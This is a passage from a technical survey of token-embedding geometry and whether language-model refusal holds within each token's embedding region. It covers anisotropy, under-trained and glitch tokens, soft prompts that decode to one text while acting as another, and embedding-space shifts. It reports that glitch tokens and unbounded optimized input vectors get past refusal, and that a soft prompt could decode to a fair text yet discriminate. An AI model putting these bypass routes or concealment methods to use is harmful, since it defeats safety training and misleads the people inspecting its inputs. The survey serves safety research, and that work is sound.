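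The eight models do not represent all open-weight models. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) computed the mean cosine plus two standard deviations for dozens of open-weight models and found two groups. One group, mostly models with higher-dimensional embeddings, scored below 0.1. The other scored above 0.2, typically with mean cosines between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all of its models had tied embeddings. By the same calculation, seven of the eight tables surveyed here score below 0.1, and LLaDA-8B-Instruct scores 0.11. The shared direction shrinks a cell by about 5% at a mean cosine of 0.1 and by about 68% at 0.9.

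Large models don't always have low anisotropy. Guha found that Gemma 7B was an extreme outlier, with a score close to 1. Shravan found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest of the six models in that comparison. The eight-model survey is a poor guide to such models, so one has to measure their embedding tables directly.

### Why embeddings share a direction

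Much of the research on anisotropy concerns hidden states, the vectors that a model computes in its layers, rather than the input embeddings it looks up. Cosines between hidden states can be far higher than those between input embeddings. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) reports average cosines of 0.93 to 0.97 between texts represented by averaged outputs of DeBERTa, a model related to BERT. Cell size depends only on the input table, so hidden-state cosines don't measure it. Someone who mistook 0.95 for the ρ of an input table would wrongly conclude that its cells had lost 78% of their radius.

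As Shravan recounts, Mu and Viswanath showed in 2018 that trained word embeddings have a large average vector and a few other dominant directions, which reflect word frequency more than meaning. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described how embeddings cluster away from the origin, and Ethayarajh found anisotropy in the hidden states of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Researchers initially regarded anisotropy as a defect and looked for ways to remove it. In 2021, Biś and colleagues traced most of it to a single shift shared by all embeddings, and found that the embeddings were spread almost evenly once they subtracted the average.

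Researchers still disagree about what causes the shift. One explanation is that each training step moves the correct next token's vector in the output layer toward the model's hidden state h and moves all other tokens' vectors away from it. A rare token is seldom the correct one, so almost every step pushes its vector away.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk show that this can't be the whole explanation. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, the gradient for that token's output vector is p_i·h, or (p_i − 1)·h if i is the correct token. The probabilities add up to 1, so these gradients add up to zero, and under plain gradient descent the average embedding would never move. But developers normally use Adam, an optimizer that scales each token's update according to the size of its past gradients. This enlarges the updates of rare tokens, so the updates no longer add up to zero.

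They tested this with a version of Adam that applies the same scale to all embeddings. With standard Adam, the average vector was 0.40 to 0.82 times as long as a typical embedding, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.16 to 0.67. The modified optimizer reduced this ratio to between 0.01 and 0.14, or a ρ of at most 0.02. Since they changed only the optimizer for the embeddings, this is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the shift in tied models.

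Tying the input and output tables would explain how a shift on the output side reaches the input table. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* compares versions of OLMo-1B early in training. Vector lengths in the tied matrix follow nearly the same pattern as those in a separate output matrix, while a separate input table has barely changed from its random initialization. This fits Guha's finding that nearly all strongly anisotropic tables are tied. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), tying lowered the mean cosine compared with separate output matrices. A tied matrix could well be less anisotropic than those and still more anisotropic than a separate input table.

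Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, argue that anisotropy doesn't require rare tokens. They found high cosines between hidden states in models that read characters or bytes, and in many speech and image models. In an untrained layer, adding a shared vector to the inputs made attention focus more sharply on a few positions. They suggest that training favors this sharp attention, which produces the shared direction. This is good evidence about hidden states, but it doesn't explain why some input tables have mean cosines of 0.02 and others 0.5.

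In the latest re-examination, *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues study how anisotropy develops during training. For ten models, they took hidden states from the first 30% of training and found the few directions in which these varied most. Early in training, the gradients were often at least ten times as strong along those directions as along an equal number of others. The effect usually weakened later, which led them to suggest that anisotropy forms early and then persists. Part of this result follows from how gradients are computed, because the gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of products with its input vectors and is naturally larger where those vary most. They also removed the chosen directions from the gradients, which usually left the remainder more evenly spread than removing other directions did. That is better evidence for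 their account, but like the argument from attention, it mainly concerns the layers.

The optimizer and weight tying are the best-supported causes of anisotropy in input tables. A developer who leaves the input and output matrices untied can expect cells close to the size implied by the angles between unrelated tokens, though Guha found some exceptions in both directions.

### Crowding around a token

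The nearest neighbor determines the inner radius, but not how the other neighbors are arranged. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) counts the tokens within each distance r of a given token. If nearby tokens evenly filled an n-dimensional surface, the count would grow as rⁿ, so the slope of log count against log r estimates the local dimension n. On a smooth, gently curved surface (a manifold), this slope should stay the same as r grows. For the dollar sign in GPT-2, the slope changes at r = 3.8 and r = 4.0.

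The changes were statistically significant for 68 of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 and for 33 to 54 tokens in each of Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Even these few exceptions are enough to show that the token embeddings as a whole don't lie on one such surface.

Estimates of the local dimension are much less certain. For Llemma-7B, the median estimate was 4,096 at smaller distances and 11 at larger ones. An earlier paper, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024), used a different range of distances and got about 10 for the same model. Lee and colleagues instead counted how many directions account for 95% of the variation among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbors. In GPT-2 Medium, the counts for their example tokens ranged from 508 to 635, compared with about 605 for random vectors. By that measure, many tokens have neighborhoods about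 as varied as a random vector's.

A low local dimension means that a token's close neighbors lie in relatively few directions, so its cell is narrow in those directions and wide in most others. In the 2024 paper, for example, GPT-2's tokens with digits in them have a median local dimension of about 16, compared with about 500 for its other tokens. A cell with a positive inner radius still has as many dimensions as the embeddings, because it contains a ball with that many dimensions.

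Robinson and colleagues predict that models will behave unstably near the irregular tokens. They base this on a theorem about how token sequences map to outputs, and they didn't test the models' replies. An irregular arrangement of tokens doesn't by itself make a model sensitive to small shifts in its input vectors, because the model's output probabilities change continuously with those vectors wherever the tokens lie.

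## Rare and under-trained tokens

Most large vocabularies contain under-trained tokens, which occurred rarely or never in the model's training data. Their embeddings are often nearly identical to one another or close to the origin. Under the Euclidean rule, this gives them tiny cells, and a single embedding near the origin also shrinks the cells of ordinary tokens. Refusal training probably includes very few of these tokens, so a model's refusal may be untested even at their exact embeddings.

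### How the output layer pushes rare tokens

One explanation for anisotropy is that training mostly pushes a rare token's output vector away from the model's hidden states and seldom pulls it toward them. Because all rare tokens are pushed away from the same hidden states, they move in a similar direction. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) separated the pushes at positions where a common token is correct from those at positions where another rare token is correct.

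To test whether this affects the whole table, Yu and colleagues trained a six-layer model on about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They counted the least frequent 20% of the vocabulary as rare and, in one run, froze those tokens' vectors at their starting values. They measured how evenly the vectors spread by computing Z(a) = Σ exp(w·a), summed over all token vectors w, for a set of directions a. The ratio of the smallest Z to the largest is 1 for a perfectly even spread and near 0 when the vectors share a strong common direction. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

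| | Normal training | Rare tokens frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness, all tokens | 0.293 | 0.739 |
| Evenness, frequent tokens | 0.426 | 0.840 |
| Evenness, rare tokens | 0.198 | 0.831 |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 20.77 | 20.78 |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 814 | 3,018 |

The improvement among rare tokens is unsurprising, because frozen vectors stay where they started. The improvement among frequent tokens is much stronger evidence that training the rare vectors also makes the rest of the embedding table less even. When the researchers unfroze the rare vectors partway through training, evenness fell steeply for rare tokens and then for frequent ones.

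Freezing made the model much worse at predicting rare tokens because it also removed the pulls. The researchers addressed this with adaptive gradient gating, which mainly weakens the push from positions where a common token is correct, multiplying it by the rare token's average number of occurrences per training step (at most a few hundredths). In a 24-layer model, this raised evenness from 0.377 to 0.813 and cut the perplexity of rare tokens from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.51. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) instead increases the training signal for rare tokens by sharing part of each update among tokens with similar grammatical roles. This also reduced anisotropy, though it was measured in the hidden states of a small model.

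These results are compatible with Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's finding about the Adam optimizer, because freezing or gating suppresses the same rare-token updates that Adam enlarges.

### Shared and separate tables

The push directly changes a token's cell in a tied model. In an untied model it affects only the output matrix, so the input row of a token that never occurs in the training text gets a gradient of exactly zero.

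That row can still change, because many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the length of an unseen token's row after T steps is

‖e_T‖ = ‖e₀‖ · (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

If a token never appears in training, weight decay shrinks its embedding row to almost zero length without changing the row's direction. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this in OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with public training data, whose training schedule should shrink an unseen row by a factor of roughly 10¹¹ to 10¹². The embedding table has 251 rows shorter than 10⁻⁶, and 250 of them have lengths between 3.2 × 10⁻¹² and 3.5 × 10⁻¹². None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did occur had an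 embedding length between 0.11 and 0.60. In small models trained for the purpose, either tying the input and output embedding tables or exempting embeddings from weight decay kept all unseen rows at normal length.

Some untied models have no such rows. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and the software behind Pythia applies decay only to weights that a training step uses. In these models, the rows for unseen tokens stay near their starting lengths.

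### Finding and counting under-trained tokens

These differences let researchers find under-trained tokens from the weights alone. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) rank the tokens of untied models from shortest to longest input embedding. For tied models, they average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and rank the other tokens by cosine similarity to that average. They exclude tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text, as well as fragments of characters.

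They then tested the top 2% of each ranking with three repetitive prompts that make a model very likely to repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on all three prompts. For OLMo v1.7, they tested the whole vocabulary and confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2%, so the ranking misses few of the worst cases.

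| Model | Tables | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | Untied | 14 / 993 | 0.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | Untied | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| Gemma 7B | Tied | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | Untied | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | Tied | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Untied | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |

Land and Bartolo confirmed under-trained tokens in all 24 models they list, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's seems to be a major cause. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, three times as many as GPT-2 XL. In StarCoder2, a single document about the maximum length of Java variable names produced several under-trained tokens.

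The problem persists in newer models. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reported an audit of 291 open-weight repositories. They looked for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input embeddings have a norm below 10⁻⁶. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with untied input and output embeddings, including Llama-3.1-8B, but in none of the 101 models with tied embeddings. Many of the tokens are ordinary strings, such as Telugu and Basque word fragments, Mongolian words and pieces of code. The 101 tied models may still contain under-trained tokens, because tying only prevents the embeddings from shrinking.

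*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers for ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary failed at least one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. Even on repetition alone, 7% to 10% failed. The test is far easier to fail than earlier ones, so these figures don't show a hundredfold increase since 2024. It requires an exact answer to a single request, and a model may misspell a token it has seen often or miscount its characters.

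A better tokenizer could reduce the number of under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two one-billion-parameter models with tied embeddings, whose tokenizers share the first 90% of their vocabulary. The model whose tokenizer filled the last 10% with multi-word tokens, rather than more word fragments, had far fewer embeddings close to those of deliberately unused tokens.

### Tiny cells and a face at half length

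In a tied table, unseen tokens tend to become nearly identical. Consider two unseen tokens i and j under plain gradient descent with weight decay. At a position with hidden state h, the difference between their vectors changes from w_i − w_j to

(1 − ηλ)(w_i − w_j) − η(p_i − p_j)h

Weight decay shrinks the difference between the two tokens' vectors. The second term usually shrinks it further, because the token whose vector points more toward h has the higher probability and is pushed away from h more strongly. Adam changes the sizes of these steps, but Land and Bartolo likewise expect unseen tokens to receive similar updates and share a direction.

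If two embeddings have equal length and a cosine of 0.999, their inner radius is at most 0.022 embedding lengths, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for a typical token in the eight-model survey. Much less random noise is also needed to change the token. In a cluster of 500 such embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, half of all random shifts change the token at a relative noise size of about 0.67, instead of about 14. But these shifts mostly replace one under-trained token with a near-duplicate, so the model receives almost the same input, and a tiny cell doesn't show that refusal is fragile there.

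Near-zero rows in untied tables have an even smaller inner radius, about 2 × 10⁻¹² in OLMoE. Like rows of length zero, they put a face halfway between every ordinary embedding and the origin, which limits the inner radius of every ordinary token to 0.5 embedding lengths. If all ordinary embeddings are equally long, this limit affects only tokens whose nearest ordinary neighbor has a cosine below 0.5. At Llama's mean nearest-neighbor cosine, the inner radius falls 14%, from 0.58 to 0.50, but for its more crowded tokens it stays at 0.40.

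Hundreds of near-zero rows cut off little more than a single one does, because they all lie at almost the same point. Random noise also rarely crosses the extra face. In 4,096 dimensions, a random shift crosses it only 0.07% of the time at κ = 10 and about 1.2% of the time at κ = 14.2. The cosine rule avoids the problem because decay leaves a row's direction unchanged, so its cone stays about as wide as any other.

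Anyone who uses the Euclidean rule therefore has to decide which rows count as tokens. Of the 291 repositories, 92 have at least one row shorter than 10⁻⁶, but in 25 of those 92, no such row is reachable from text. Leaving out unreachable rows removes only faces that don't separate text tokens from each other, while leaving out reachable rows would make the cells larger by ignoring tokens that a user can type.

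How a model responds near such a row depends on its architecture. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues shrank an embedding in the middle of a text from length 1 to below 10⁻³⁰, and the largest entry of the loss gradient stayed between 56 and 98. With a gradient of that size, swapping one near-zero embedding for another makes practically no difference. The model in effect receives an empty input at that position, and its first attention layer fills in information from earlier tokens.

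Gated models, which replace some or all attention with a running summary of the text, can be extremely sensitive to small changes in very short embeddings. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, the largest gradient entry was about 0.18 divided by the embedding's length, down to lengths of 10⁻³⁰. By a linear estimate, shifting such an embedding by its own length could change the loss by about 0.18. The region in which a model behaves consistently can therefore be very small, although the measurement was of text prediction, not refusal.

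### Refusal at the centers of rare cells

Refusal training covers the embeddings of common tokens in some prompts, but whether it covers those of under-trained tokens is doubtful. Liu and colleagues sampled 8,000 documents from each of 15 text collections and found no reachable near-zero tokens in English web text, English instruction data, code or mathematics, though they found some in multilingual instruction data. These were not refusal datasets, but English refusal data is unlikely to contain many such tokens either.

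Some under-trained tokens are common in chat prompts. In the base version of Kimi-Linear-48B, the tag that marks a user's message has a near-zero embedding, but it occurs in every chat prompt. Full fine-tuning on chats, including refusals, would train that embedding. LoRA, a common method that needs less memory, trains small added matrices and usually leaves the embedding table frozen, in which case that embedding would not change.

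A model may still refuse a harmful request that contains an under-trained token, because it may recognize the harm from the many other tokens a prompt normally contains. If the under-trained token carries the essential meaning, the model may fail to recognize the harm, but it may also fail to give useful help.

Researchers have documented odd behavior with these tokens, but most of it offers little evidence about refusal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, identified 7,895 tokens that seven models failed to repeat, spell or measure correctly. The most common symptoms were spelling mistakes and random characters. The researchers worded their prompts to keep safety refusals from interfering with the tests. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens could help people get around a model's safeguards, but they tested only whether models could reproduce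 the tokens.

Tang and colleagues found unsafe answers to 23.4% of harmful requests containing glitch tokens, compared with 6.1% after replacing those tokens with others that spell the same text. Since the text was identical, this is good evidence that the choice of tokens affects safety. It is weaker evidence about under-trained tokens specifically, because their definition of a glitch token covers up to a fifth of the vocabulary and includes tokens whose only fault is a wrong character count. The exact rates are also uncertain, because an AI model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 93% of the time.

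These tests all used exact token embeddings, so they cover only the centers of cells. If refusal is less reliable there for rare tokens, measurements around common tokens will overstate how well refusal covers the whole vocabulary. The repair can't help with shifted vectors, because it works on token IDs, and a prompt supplied as vectors doesn't contain any.

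## Soft prompts that read as one text and act as another

A prompt made of vectors can decode to one text while the model behaves as if it had received another. Researchers have shown this several times for harmless tasks such as classification and mathematics, but there is less evidence for refusal. Shifting the vectors without changing the decoded text has made safety-trained models respond more safely to harmful requests, and one attempt to make them respond less safely this way failed.

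### Prompt tuning and its nearest tokens

Prompt tuning adapts a model to a task without changing its weights. Developers put a short sequence of free vectors, the soft prompt, in front of the embedded text and train only those vectors until the model gives the desired outputs. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* introduced the method for T5, a family of Google models. For the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, a five-vector prompt has only 20,480 adjustable numbers. With a 100-vector prompt, prompt tuning did as well on a set of language-understanding tasks as retraining the whole model.

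The researchers then looked up the vocabulary tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each learned vector. The top five usually formed a tight group, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", while random vectors had no such groups. But the nearest tokens didn't form an understandable prompt when read in order, and gave at most a hint of the subject. For example, "science", "technology" and "engineering" came up often for a question set that was about one-fifth nature or science.

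If training started from the embeddings of the possible answers, those answers often remained among the nearest tokens at the end. A nearest token may therefore reflect where training began rather than what the vector learned. The same doubt applies to *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), which trained single vectors to control the language or length of a reply in Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B. The vector for French was closest to the token "French", and the cosines for the language vectors ranged from 0.44 to 0.52. But each vector had started as the average embedding of a written instruction, so it was already close to related words. Another vector, which started at zero and learned to combine instructions, ended up far from any meaningful word.

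### The Prompt Waywardness study

Khashabi and colleagues asked whether a soft prompt's decoded text must relate to its effect. They hypothesized that for any model, task and target text, some soft prompt decodes to the target text and performs the task almost as well as the best soft prompt of the same length, even if the text is irrelevant to the task or describes the opposite one.

To find such prompts, they minimized a sum of two terms:

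total loss = task loss + γ · (1/L) · Σ ‖pᵢ − eᵢ‖²

Here L is the number of tokens in the target text, pᵢ is the soft prompt's vector at position i, and eᵢ is the embedding of the target text's token at that position. The first term rewards correct answers and the second keeps the vectors near the target text. The experiments mostly used γ = 0.01, so moving every vector by a distance of 1 adds only 0.01 to the loss. The penalty therefore discourages large shifts but doesn't forbid them.

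The main experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification tasks. The 62 target texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 sentences from a large text collection, including a line of computer code. For each task and target, the researchers trained one prompt with the penalty and one without it, three times each. Every prompt started at its target text's exact embeddings.

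| Task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative loss | Word overlap with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer sought (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

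On four of the five tasks, the decoded prompts had an average word overlap of at least 94% with the target text, and the prompts lost no more than 2% of their accuracy. The overlap is an F1 score, which penalizes both missing and extra words. It ignores articles, punctuation and word endings, so it can slightly overstate how closely the texts match.

An overlap below 100% means that some vectors left their cells. In a text of 14 words, roughly the average length, one wrong word lowers the overlap to 93%. The wrong words were sometimes useful for the task. One prompt for rating film reviews should have decoded to a sentence about "passive sheep" but decoded to "terrible sheep" instead, and "terrible" is a natural label for a bad review. That prompt scored 53.6%, while one that decoded to the sentence word for word scored 51.2%. Leaving the cell may have helped a little, but it wasn't necessary,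 since the word-for-word prompt also beat the 50.3% average without any penalty.

A target text that correctly described the task gave no advantage. The researchers wrote five accurate descriptions of each task and trained prompts to stay near them. The average relative loss was 1.6%, about the same as for irrelevant texts.

Longer prompts made it easier to combine high overlap with high accuracy. Accurate prompts of four tokens stayed below 60% overlap, while those of 14 or more came close to 100% with little loss of accuracy. This may be because every additional vector gives training more numbers to adjust, so each vector can stay closer to its token. The total shift across a prompt also grows with its length even if no single vector moves farther.

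Larger models lost less accuracy. On the two-class film reviews, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 0.5% to 0.7% for the two middle sizes and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). The researchers kept the overlap above 98% in this comparison, so a looser match to the text doesn't explain the larger models' advantage.

### Infinitely many vectors for one text

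Khashabi and colleagues explain their results by arguing that each token has exactly one embedding, but infinitely many vectors decode to it. They prove this for every decoding rule based on a true distance. In Euclidean space, the proof rests on the fact that the ball within the inner radius contains infinitely many points.

This proof doesn't cover the dot-product rule used in the experiments, because that rule isn't based on a distance. Under that rule, a token's cell can be empty. This doesn't undermine the experiments, because the researchers decoded their prompts directly and usually recovered the target text.

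The number of vectors in a cell doesn't determine how differently a model responds to them. A ball a billionth as wide also contains infinitely many points, and a model will respond to nearly all of them in the same way. The argument therefore depends on its other step, that a deep network can respond very differently to nearby inputs. Khashabi and colleagues support this with earlier theory on the expressive power of deep networks and with the smaller losses in larger models. This is reasonable evidence that a network's responses can vary a great deal within a cell, but how much a particular model's refusal varies there depends on its weights, which refusal training changes.

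### From GPT-2 to refusal

The study provides limited evidence about refusal because GPT-2, released in 2019, had no safety training, so the soft prompts had no learned refusal to overcome. GPT-2 also wasn't trained to follow instructions, so an unrelated instruction may have had little influence on it even at the exact embeddings. A modern chat model could be harder to steer away from the text it receives.

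The tasks were also probably easier to influence than refusal is. To classify a film review, the model only has to favor one of a few labels, while a harmful answer usually requires many coherent sentences. Under the dot-product rule, each cell is a cone that extends without limit, so a vector can decode to the target while lying far from the target's embedding. Khashabi and colleagues showed that the decoded text can stay the same, but they did not show that the shifts were smaller than the inner radius.

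### Later soft prompts

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest replication on current models. It used soft prompts of 256 vectors to transfer skills from models improved by reinforcement learning to the same models before that training. The soft prompts recovered at least 90% of the improvement in 22 of 23 tests on mathematics, programming and multi-step computer tasks.

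The vectors started as embeddings of tokens sampled from the vocabulary, and no penalty kept them close to those embeddings during training. In all six models that Zhang and colleagues examined, 84% to 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest one after training. At 84%, about 40 of the 256 vectors had a different nearest token, so not every prompt kept its whole text.

In five of the six models, the vectors ended far from their starting embeddings, with a median cosine of 0.25 to 0.34, or an angle of 70 to 75 degrees. A shift at right angles to the embedding would have to be 2.8 to 3.9 embedding lengths long to produce that angle, more than four times the typical inner radius of 0.5 to 0.6. Most of the shifts still left the token unchanged, as random shifts of that size would.

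The sixth model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, is the most relevant to small shifts. Its vectors kept a cosine of 0.999 with their starting embeddings, so they moved sideways by only about 4% or 5% of an embedding length. A high cosine may mean less here than in other models, because a larger GPT-OSS model has an unusually strong shared direction, which brings all its tokens close together by this measure. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the prompt moved the model's next-token probabilities toward those of the improved model. The untrained starting vectors closed 2% of the gap, and the trained ones closed 86.8%. Written instructions to check each result closed at most 2.1%, although checking results was the main habit the soft prompt had added.

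This is strong evidence that waywardness isn't limited to GPT-2. In one respect it goes further than the original study, since most of the vectors still decoded to the same tokens even though nothing in the training encouraged this. But the decoded text was a string of random words, so it contained no clear instruction for the model to disregard.

A soft prompt's nearest tokens are sometimes informative. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained soft prompts for models that process both images and text. Replacing each learned vector with its nearest text token kept most of the improvement. When a prompt had to stand in for an object's name, its vectors were also close to image patches that showed the object. How informative the nearest tokens are seems to depend on the model and on what the prompt had to learn.

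Other methods can recover some of the content that an inspector may miss by reading only a soft prompt's nearest tokens. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe soft prompts in ordinary language. The descriptions, when used as prompts, kept on average 32% of the soft prompts' performance. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could supply a soft prompt for ranking job applicants that decodes to a fair description of the task but discriminates against a minority.

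### How often optimized shifts change a token

Soft prompts are usually added alongside the user's text. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) shifted the embeddings of the text itself and measured how often the decoded tokens changed. They tested Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on four classification tasks and two tasks that involved summarizing news or writing headlines. For each input, they moved the embeddings one step in the direction that most increased the model's error, limiting the total shift across all tokens to 0.1.

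No tokens changed on any of the six tasks when decoded by cosine similarity. Even in the closest case, the original token led the next one by 0.07. If their embeddings have equal length, the face between them is about 0.19 embedding lengths from the original. The average shift per token was much smaller, ranging from 0.0013 for news articles, where the total was spread over many more tokens, to 0.0075 for one set of tweets.

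A token-change rate of zero is unsurprising for shifts this small, but in a separate robustness test, optimized shifts lowered the average task score from 53.2 to 32.3. The researchers counted token changes only for single-step shifts, so the two results are compatible but don't show that every damaging shift preserved the text. Training the model against embedding shifts reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

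These were ordinary tasks, and the errors included wrong topics and poor summaries. A model this fragile on such tasks could still refuse reliably, because refusal may have a larger margin than a choice between similar labels.

### Refusal inside the cell

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, changed models' refusal behavior with embedding shifts that mostly preserved the prompts' text. They started from written safety prompts, which are instructions placed before a user's request, and optimized their embeddings to make a model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They did this for three safety prompts in each of eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters. Under the Euclidean rule, 18 of the 24 optimized prompts decoded to exactly the original text, and the other six differed slightly.

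With the most detailed of the three prompts, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 10.3% to 1.4% on one test set and from 9.8% to 1.6% on another. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 7.1% to 2.0%. In Llama 2, which had extensive safety training, these refusals fell from 19% to 5%. Shifts of this kind can therefore make refusal more or less likely, depending on the request. But only mistaken refusals became less likely, and the embeddings of the user's request did not change. The averages may include some of the six prompts whose text changed.

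Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, shifted the request's embeddings to make the model's answers safer. They scored the answers with OpenAI's content classifier and adjusted the embeddings for up to ten rounds, stopping once the harm score fell below 0.1. The adjusted embeddings decoded to the original tokens in every case. The table gives the number of flagged answers to 2,000 harmful requests worded to get around safety training.

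| Model | Flagged at exact embeddings | Flagged after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 |

The same classifier guided the search and graded the result, so the zeros partly result from the stopping rule. The scores measure how harmful the first 128 tokens of an answer are, not whether the model refused, so a harmless but useful answer counts as safe and a refusal that repeats the harmful request can score badly. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that safety-trained models can respond differently to vectors that decode to the same request.

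For the 218 requests flagged in Llama, the same combination of cells contains both a point with an unsafe answer and a point with a safe one. The unsafe point is the exact embedding of the request's text, so these requests already get past the model's safety training as ordinary text. The result therefore doesn't show that unsafe points exist around requests the model refuses as text.

Saglam and Kalogerias also tried to make answers more harmful and report that this failed, though they give no figures. They take the failure as indirect evidence that safety training creates a broad region of refusal around each prompt. Their other explanation is that aligned models' answers usually start with harm scores close to zero, so the differences between trial shifts were mostly noise and gave the search no useful direction. Such a search may miss a nearby shift that makes answers more harmful, so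 its failure is at best modest evidence about typical shifts and little evidence about the worst case.

Zhang and colleagues attached four soft prompts, for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, to a model with 4 billion parameters and tested whether it answered safe requests and refused unsafe ones. Its score rose from 80.4% to 88.2%, but the score combines both kinds of request, so refusal of unsafe ones might have improved or worsened. The researchers caution that leaving a model's weights unchanged doesn't guarantee that it stays safe with a soft prompt attached.

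### Vectors without a size limit

In 2024, researchers found that optimized input vectors overcame refusal in the open models they tested. They didn't limit how far the vectors could move, so the result doesn't show that refusal fails inside a token's cell. An optimized vector may decode to a different token than the one it started from, and a vector added to the prompt has no original token to preserve.

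The lack of a limit doesn't show that the vectors left their cells either. Under the cosine rule, every cell extends infinitely far from the origin, and most of Zhang and colleagues' vectors kept their tokens after moving several embedding lengths. Only decoding the vectors would show whether the text stayed the same. Even if it did, the model could fail several embedding lengths away and still refuse at every point within the inner radius.

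## Random noise, smoothing and certified regions

Small random shifts of a prompt's embeddings rarely change the decoded text, and indirect evidence suggests they rarely stop a model from refusing either. But no published study appears to have measured how often a current chat model refuses ordinary harmful requests under random in-cell noise. The closest experiments added noise to prompts that had already gotten past refusal, or to the model's weights. Testing with random in-cell noise would show how a model behaves at typical points in a cell. Proofs that cover every point in a region exist only for much smaller models and other tasks.

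### Training on noisy embeddings

Ordinary training uses only exact token embeddings, but Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, fine-tuned models on instructions and answers while adding fresh random noise to the input embeddings at every step. For a text of L tokens with d coordinates each, they draw the noise for every coordinate evenly between −1 and 1 and multiply it by α/√(Ld), where α sets the noise scale. A number drawn this way has a mean square of 1/3, so the noise across the whole text has a length of about α/√3, and

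shift per token ≈ α / √(3L)

| Noise scale | Text of 100 tokens | Text of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| α = 5 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| α = 15 | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Training texts could be up to 512 tokens long, but the answers in Alpaca, one of the datasets, average only 270 characters. Most Alpaca texts therefore received larger shifts than the shifts listed in the last column.

The relative noise size κ depends on the length of Llama-2's embeddings, which Jain and colleagues don't report. If that length is about 1, close to OLMo-1B's 0.8 to 1.0, κ roughly equals the values in the table. At 512 tokens, even the larger shift would then be shorter than the typical inner radius of 0.5 to 0.6 embedding lengths. At 100 tokens and α = 15, the shift would be longer than that radius, but random noise of this size would change even 10% of ordinary tokens only if the embeddings were less than a tenth as long as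 assumed.

The researchers added noise to the token embeddings of 5,200 Alpaca texts and looked up the nearest token for each noisy vector. In all seven models tested, no token changed at noise scales up to α = 15, the largest used in training. Some tokens changed at α = 25 and above.

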